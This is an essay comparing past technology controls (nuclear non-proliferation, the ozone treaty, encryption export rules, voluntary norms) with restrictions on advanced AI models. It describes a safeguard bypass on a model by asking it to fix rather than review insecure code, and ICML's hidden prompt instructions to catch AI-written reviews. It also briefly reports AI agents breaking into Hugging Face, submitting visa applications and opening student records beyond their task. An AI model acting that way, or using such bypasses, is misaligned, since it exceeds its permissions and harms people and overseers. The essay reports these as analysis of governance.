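The United States first tried to contain nuclear technology by keeping it secret. A 1946 law stopped officials from sharing nuclear information even with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union and Britain developed their own bombs anyway. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries with nuclear knowledge should instead help others use it for electricity, medicine and farming, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States and the Soviet Union then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful uses and to check that nobody was diverting material into weapons.

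The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned the offer into a bargain. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire a bomb and to accept IAEA inspections, and the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers agreed to this only once each could destroy the other and both stood to gain from stopping the bomb's spread.

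Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium each site holds, and IAEA inspectors check these declarations by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and leaving cameras running between visits. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for a first bomb. At first they checked little beyond what governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered countries an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

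In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries became able to build a bomb, and only 10 of them did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason the others did not, because some of them relied on American protection or never wanted a bomb. The treaty also failed to stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

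### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists.

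A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, so the agreements could be a sign of that ambition rather than its cause. Other researchers got different results. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) reports that Matthew Kroenig blamed only sensitive help, such as equipment for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Philipp Bleek's statistical models supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and in some of them civilian help was associated with a lower chance of getting the bomb. Bleek suspected an unmeasured factor was responsible.

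Hymans thinks foreign nuclear assistance can hold back a weapons programme. Yugoslavia received generous assistance from both sides in the Cold War, and its scientists made contacts abroad. They could then argue with the government or leave the country, and the nuclear programme collapsed. The mechanism is plausible, but one case isn't enough to tell how common it is.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked whether power reactors lead to bombs. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, against 0.25% for countries without one. Counting reactors under construction reverses the result, to 0.51% against 0.20%. But that 0.51% represents only four weapons programmes, including Iran's, which began while work on the country's power reactor had stopped. After allowing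 for wealth and industrial capacity, Miller found no clear link, though with so few cases the study could have missed a weak one.

Miller argues that power reactors make a country easier to watch and punish. They attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and most depend on imported fuel. Only 12 countries made fuel for the most common type of reactor in 2017, while 31 ran nuclear power programmes, so a government caught building a bomb could lose part of its electricity supply. Countries that wanted to avoid attention, such as Israel and North Korea, built secret reactors instead.

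Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because Miller left out research reactors like the one India used. A supplier that provides both a power station and its fuel has lasting leverage over the customer. Training and plutonium-producing equipment are riskier to share, because the customer can keep using them after the supplier objects.

### Ozone and encryption

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has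 joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so countries had little to gain by staying out. A fund helped poorer members pay for new equipment. Governments also exempted essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, until manufacturers had alternatives.

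Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

American controls on encryption exports failed in the 1990s. Early in the decade, the law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could readily export software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used 250 computers to try the possibilities and found a key in three and a half hours. Americans could meanwhile use 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

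Encryption is mathematics that anyone can write down. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government abandoned most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000.

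Export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years. People with something to hide could get it anyway, so the restriction mostly weakened the security of people who weren't trying to evade it. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make about a third of secure websites use the weak keys once meant for export.

### What the successful restrictions had in common

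Five conditions help to explain these results. AI meets some of them only in part.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Encryption | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Chemical plants | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Detectable violations | Usually, with inspections | Yes, from air samples | Rarely | Large data centres, but not copied models |
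| Substitutes | Imported reactor fuel | Safer chemicals | Foreign software | Open-weight models |
| Producers | A few governments | A few companies | Anyone with a computer | A few leaders, with others months behind |
| Agreement on the harm | Broad | Broad by the late 1980s | Little | Partial |

Whether a restriction works depends partly on whether the available substitutes carry the same hazard. Refrigerator makers who gave up CFCs could buy another coolant that did the same job with much less damage to the ozone layer, so the ban cost little. The American ban on strong encryption achieved little because customers could buy it from other countries. Open-weight AI models are more like the foreign encryption, because they offer the abilities a government wanted to restrict along with the useful ones.

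A chokepoint seems the hardest condition to do without, although three cases can't show which conditions are essential. The American government had clear legal authority over encryption and large companies to enforce it against, but it still couldn't stop people from copying the software.

### Controlling AI through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, was the first full account of how governments could use chips to regulate AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips in data centres that are hard to hide. Officials can count chips and stop shipments, which they can't do with ideas. The supply chain is also very narrow. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments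 could therefore see who is able to train powerful models, steer chips towards beneficial uses, and cut off developers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they advised leaving small-scale computing alone.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has tightened and loosened the rules several times, and smugglers have evaded them. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted chips.

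Some campaigners want much stricter controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Chips could have built-in limits or need a licence that the owner must renew. Governments would keep a register of chips, and sellers would check who was buying them. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware isn't ready and that the plan doesn't yet have the political support it needs.

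A limit on training computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer would need about a tenth as much after 15 months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than that.

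Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches the same test scores with less computation. That would keep the limit relevant but steadily bring more organizations under it. If the limit fell sixfold a year, it would be about 1,300 times lower after four years, and regulators would be policing universities and small companies as well as a few very large companies.

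Open-weight models weaken chip controls in another way, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Someone who needs only one working copy may use far fewer chips than the controls allow.

A developer can imitate a stronger model without having its parameters by sending it many questions and training a weaker model to produce similar answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its own R1 model. If each answer ran to 5,000 tokens (the fragments of words by which companies charge for AI), buying 800,000 of them at $40 per million tokens would cost $160,000. The developer still needs chips and a reasonable model to start from, but it avoids much of the research.

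In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an American official considered distillation the main reason China was closing the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors. A company can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, but customers can still use the answers it sells to train their own models.

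### Bans and export controls in late 2026

The most sweeping proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs, was easier to draft because a CFC can be identified by its chemical formula, while legislators have to define superintelligence by what it might do. The ban also wouldn't bind developers in other countries, although American influence over the chip supply could slow them.

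China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. It also exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases, so it could slow the export of future models without affecting those people have already downloaded.

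### Who had access to Claude Mythos Preview?

AI companies also restrict their own models by releasing them only to selected users. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that could use it for defence: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access, and many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

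Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly without permission since the day it was announced. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating whether they had entered through a supplier's systems, and that the company told Bloomberg it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The group apparently used the model as a service that Anthropic could cut off. A stolen copy of the parameters would have been much worse, because Anthropic could not have cut off access to it.

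On June 2 Anthropic began extending access to about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5, which had abilities of the same class with new safeguards, but it never put the preview on general release. Only selected users therefore had access to this level of ability for about nine weeks after the announcement, or a few weeks longer for the earliest partners.

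On June 12, the American government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

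Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, described the method in an account that Willison (2026) reposted. Fable refused to review some insecure code for security problems, but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. This is hard to prevent because fixing a flaw requires finding it, and the fix shows an attacker where the flaw was.

The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on procedures for future models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

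Selective access has since become routine. In October Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic can therefore sell the useful abilities widely and reserve some of the dangerous ones for vetted customers, as long as the safeguards work and nobody copies the parameters.

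### What restriction costs and what delay is worth

Restriction gives power to whoever decides on the exceptions. Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI systems while continuing to use its own models for that research. It disclosed this policy when it released the model, but users could not tell when the limits were affecting their answers. After protests, it agreed to show users each time a limit applied, but it kept the limits. Jeremy Howard objected, in a post that Willison quoted, that a company worried about AI improving itself should instead stop using its best model for AI research and let everyone else use it. His proposal would reduce the leader's advantage but wouldn't necessarily slow AI development, since rivals could use the model to catch up and then overtake the leader.

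Restrictions also give governments power. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access to AI a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. If other countries respond by developing their own, a restriction could create independent suppliers that later make it ineffective, as American encryption controls helped foreign software companies. Hatz notes a similar complaint that nuclear control by a club of advanced countries can deepen global inequality. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Hatz's review, aims to address this by sharing AI's benefits with countries that accept the rules.

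Restricting a technology can also deprive defenders of useful tools. The first 50 or so partners in Anthropic's programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months. Organisations outside the programme could not run the same checks on their own software.

Supporters of restriction reply that slowing the spread of a technology is valuable even if others eventually obtain it. In the 1970s the United States blocked or limited sales of enrichment and plutonium-extraction equipment to several countries. Two of them, South Korea and Taiwan, later gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure. Delay worked there because it gave the governments time to change their minds. Criminals will probably still want to break into computers next year, so slowing the spread of AI mainly helps if defenders use the time to prepare.

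A restriction can prevent a lot of harm even if it leaks. Suppose everyone with access to a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster with it. The yearly risk is about 2% with 200 users, about 11% if the model leaks to another 1,000 people, and almost 100% if a million people have it. The example slightly overstates the benefit of restriction, because someone who steals access is probably more dangerous than a vetted user. The benefit also disappears if one of the thieves publishes the model.

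The value of the delay also depends on who has access in the meantime. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best tools to defend themselves, but it had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations.

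## When are norms enough?

Anthropic chose on its own to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. No law required it to, and a rival with a similar model could have chosen differently. A norm binds a whole group, and members who break it have to answer to the others. Groups can agree on norms faster than legislatures pass laws, but members can also drop a norm once it becomes inconvenient.

### The biologists who paused

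In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

Berg met a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. In July they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause some experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. The pause covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,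 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with some lawyers and reporters. The scientists replaced the pause with safeguards that depended on each experiment's risk. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) matched each type of experiment to one of four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed rooms with airlocks. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The scientists deferred a few experiments, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous germs.

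The rules were purely voluntary for only about 16 months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, made a version of them a condition of its grants. The following year, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and started again, but the story became public and a Senate committee questioned them.

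Most of the feared hazards never appeared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. The scale made this easier because officials could move one type of experiment down a level without reconsidering the rules as a whole.

The pause was also a fairly small sacrifice, since scientists lost some months of work and so did their competitors. *Time* compares it with 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Nazi Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published his results, and the attempt temporarily collapsed. Berg's group was luckier, because one determined laboratory could have broken their pause in the same way.

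The organisers of the Asilomar conference left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons, and a professional norm could do nothing to stop it.

### The utilities that inspected each other

Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, each American nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself", as officials later told the political scientist Joseph Rees. The accident happened at one company's plant but turned the public and regulators against every nuclear utility. Nine months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", meaning that an industry's members hold each other to shared standards.

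INPO inspects each site about every two years. As of 2010, a team had about 20 people, some permanent staff and the rest on loan from other utilities. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watched operators handle simulated emergencies. It then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

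Utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants. It expects its customers to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with good INPO grades.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed these norms with its power to close a plant. From 1984, INPO inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, and the NRC shut the plant in 1987. An industry panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that INPO caused the dismissals by passing damaging information to the NRC. It also cites Rees and Neil Gunningham's argument that utilities keep policing each other partly because they fear stricter regulation if they stop.

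World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s and not at all by 2010, while workers' exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO can't take all the credit for these improvements, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and utilities earn more from reactors that run without interruption. INPO also failed to catch the leak at Davis-Besse before it corroded most of the way through the reactor's lid.

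INPO keeps its grades secret from the public. Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, listed confidentiality among the things that hold utilities to account, presumably because people speak more frankly when reporters can't quote them. But when one company's problems can hurt the others, companies also have a reason to hide them. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge, and other utilities pressed them to settle. Secrecy is tolerable in the nuclear industry because the NRC has its own inspectors.

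### How the Amish choose their technology

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, judge each technology by whether it would weaken the ties between families and neighbours. Each church district, usually 20 to 40 families, has its own set of rules, called the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion.

A decision often follows a trial, in which one member starts using a device and church leaders watch how it affects the household and its neighbours. The member has to be ready to give it up. Some families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s. Church leaders came to believe that calls encouraged gossip and replaced visits, and around 1910 they told members to remove them. Later, many districts allowed several families to share a telephone in a shed outside, where they could call a doctor but were unlikely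 to chat all evening.

The Amish also separate use from ownership. Most may ride in a car or hire a driver, but they may not own a car. Hiring costs money and takes planning, so people do it for a hospital visit or a distant wedding and otherwise stay close to home. An owner could drive off on a whim and would need the neighbours less.

A baptised member who breaks the rules and won't repent faces shunning. Other members, often including close relatives, will no longer eat at the same table as that person or do business with them. Few people outside such a community would accept such a harsh punishment. Enforcement also depends on what neighbours can see. Smartphones are easier to hide than cars, and many districts have struggled to keep them out.

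An Amish district that gives up cars gets the close community it wanted even if everyone else in Pennsylvania drives. AI companies lack this advantage, because giving up a dangerous model makes a company no safer if a competitor builds the same thing.

### Why these norms held

All three groups were small enough for members to know who was breaking the rules. One member's failure could hurt the rest. For example, a leak from one laboratory would have led to new laws for every biologist. Others could usually discover a breach through published methods, inspections or gossip. The group, or someone backing it, could impose a penalty that mattered, such as the loss of a grant, an executive's job or a place at the family table.

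Shared exposure isn't enough by itself. Suppose an accident would cost six companies $60 billion, split equally. One of them can save $300 million by skipping a safety step, which raises the chance of the accident by one percentage point. This adds $600 million to the industry's expected loss, but the company bears only $100 million of that, so it gains $200 million on balance. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty has to exceed $400 million to make skipping the step unprofitable.

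From 1975 the law made nuclear utilities share the cost of a very large accident, yet they didn't start inspecting each other until after Three Mile Island. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that the liability had little effect because no one had to pay until after a disaster.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with weaker enforcement. It launched the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Accidents had been hurting the share prices of related companies, but did so less once the programme began. However, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, the business scholar Andrew King found that the programme neither attracted more responsible companies nor made its members improve. It seems to have reassured investors without making the plants safer. King writes in Tuck School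 of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, and often use outsiders to check compliance.

Honest mistakes are another problem. If each of six well-meaning companies has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With 20 companies, it is about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. To avoid it, the companies would need to share what they know or give each other some kind of veto.

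### What AI companies promised each other

Anthropic published the first major AI safety framework in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of capability until it had matching safeguards, even if that meant pausing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers largely decide what the frameworks contain and can rewrite them.

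AI companies can change their own safety commitments, and some have. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promised to report regularly on risk, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It might still delay a model if it were ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

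Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when stopping means giving something up. Chris Painter of METR said the change showed that methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever triggering a warning.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a company acting alone, because nothing would have stopped its rivals from continuing. But if every other leading developer reasons the same way, nobody stops. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this problem, provided that someone could check whether each company had paused. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build a mechanism for a possible pause, according to August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*.

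### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks the companies agreed to set up. The first is internal controls on each model's capabilities and alignment, including controls to stop models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

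The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

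Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies had reasons to sign. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "safety is how trust is earned". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump called it "morally binding" and his adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

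The group is small, which helps, but it leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. Its members share some of the risk from one another's incidents. The public has had trouble telling one company's rogue test agent from another's, and the 2026 break-ins led to calls to pause the whole industry.

Breaches are much harder to see. August, who audits AI systems for a living, describes a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records without needing to. Engineers fixed the problem but didn't record it, because no rule required them to. August also reports that OpenAI staff saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The accord's auditors could help if companies let them examine models during testing as well as after release.

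The weakest part of governing by norms is the penalty for breaking them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Three of the 20 measures it examines are impossible under self-regulation because they need a trusted third party to certify a company's claims. The paper assumes that self-regulation has no independent certifier, so credible auditors could improve the rating. But an auditor who finds a fault can only report it to the company, unless someone else has the power to act.

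The government might supply that power, but it has sent conflicting signals, whereas utilities knew that the NRC could close a plant. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), it told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes a body meant to hold regulation back. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to the White House, which raised doubts about their independence.

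The agreement is barely two months old, so it is early to judge it. INPO took about nine years to show its strength at Peach Bottom, and AI companies may not have that long.

### How smaller communities decide about AI

Volunteer projects have also had to make rules for AI, mostly to protect their own work. In July 2026, developers of the main compiler for the programming language Haskell were discussing language models on their mailing list, and some compared them to calculators. Teo (2026) pointed the others to a paper that examines such comparisons. The analogy matters for the rules because nobody asks mathematicians to disclose that they used a calculator. A calculator's answers are reliable and no one owns the copyright in a sum, whereas a model's code can contain subtle mistakes and may closely resemble code that someone else owns.

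Other communities have settled on quite different rules:

| Community | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU, which makes software for simulating computers (2025) | No AI-generated code | Unclear copyright |
| Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system (2026) | AI allowed, with a label naming the tool; a person takes responsibility | Useful tools, but only people can vouch for code |
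| English Wikipedia (2026) | No AI-written or AI-rewritten article text, with narrow exceptions such as copyediting | False claims and invented sources |
| LessWrong, a forum for essays on AI and reasoning (2025) | AI allowed if the author checks the text and adds substantial value | Too many weak posts |

QEMU and Linux use the same legal document, which requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's maintainers decided that nobody could honestly certify this for a model's output while the law remained unsettled. The Linux developers let a person certify it and take responsibility if the certification is wrong. QEMU's rule is safer if courts side with the owners of the training data, but it also excludes good code.

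Evidence of compliance is patchy, because AI text and code are hard to recognise. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, argued in January 2026 that people who submit careless AI code won't label it, so the rule can guide only honest contributors. Wikipedia administrators may immediately delete articles with unmistakable signs, such as a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user or references to books that don't exist, but subtler cases take longer. In 2024, before the current rule, researchers at Princeton used detection software set to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. It flagged about 5% of new English articles.

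The best evidence comes from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In 2026 some of its reviewers agreed not to use AI in their reviews. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers telling language models to include particular phrases in their reviews. They caught about 500 reviewers who had broken the agreement and rejected nearly 500 papers by those reviewers. The method could detect only reviewers who gave a chatbot the whole file, so the true number was probably higher.

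Removing the incentive to cheat can work better than trying to catch people who do. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had asked people to disclose AI use when reporting security flaws, but useless reports kept arriving. In 2025, fewer than 5% of reports described a real flaw. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

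## Can society adapt faster than the hazard spreads?

Curl's developers couldn't control how strangers used chatbots, so they adapted on a small scale by no longer paying for security reports. A whole society has much more to change before a dangerous ability spreads.

### Preventing harm or learning from it

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways for a society to become safer. Under anticipation, society predicts and prevents harms, usually through a central regulator that controls each new trial. Under resilience, it lets people try things, learns from the damage and recovers. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually better.

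Wildavsky's main argument was that prevention can block learning. A regulator who forbids every trial that might go wrong never finds out which ones would have gone well. Wildavsky called such policies "trial without error" (quoted in Short's 1990 review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, which covers the book). According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

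Toasters meet both conditions, since engineers know that a toaster may fail to switch off and know how to add a second cut-off. Nobody can predict well how an advanced AI system might escape control, or be sure how to prevent it, so Wildavsky's rule would favour learning from experience. That seems wrong for a disaster that might leave no one to learn from it. The rule depends on how much people know about a harm but not on how bad the harm could be. Short made a similar objection about the natural environment, which might be damaged beyond recovery. He also objected that the people hurt by an error are often not the ones who benefit from the lesson.

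### Did the red flag hold back the car?

People who oppose early regulation of AI often cite Britain's red-flag law. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), published by AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, gives the popular account. From 1865 to 1896, the law required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Cars could go no faster than a person on foot, and the public never learned how to behave around fast vehicles.

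Parliament wrote the 1865 law with steam engines in mind, which weighed up to 14 tons, frightened horses and damaged roads. The law limited them to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, several years before Karl Benz built his first car, although someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) therefore rejects the common belief that the London to Brighton run of November 1896 celebrated the end of the flag.

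Even ministers got the flag rule wrong. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Harris told the House of Lords in April 1896 that a man with a flag had to walk 40 yards ahead of a vehicle. Two months later, Henry Chaplin told the Commons that the man had to wave a red flag 20 yards ahead. Some counties had kept the flag in local byelaws, which may explain the confusion.

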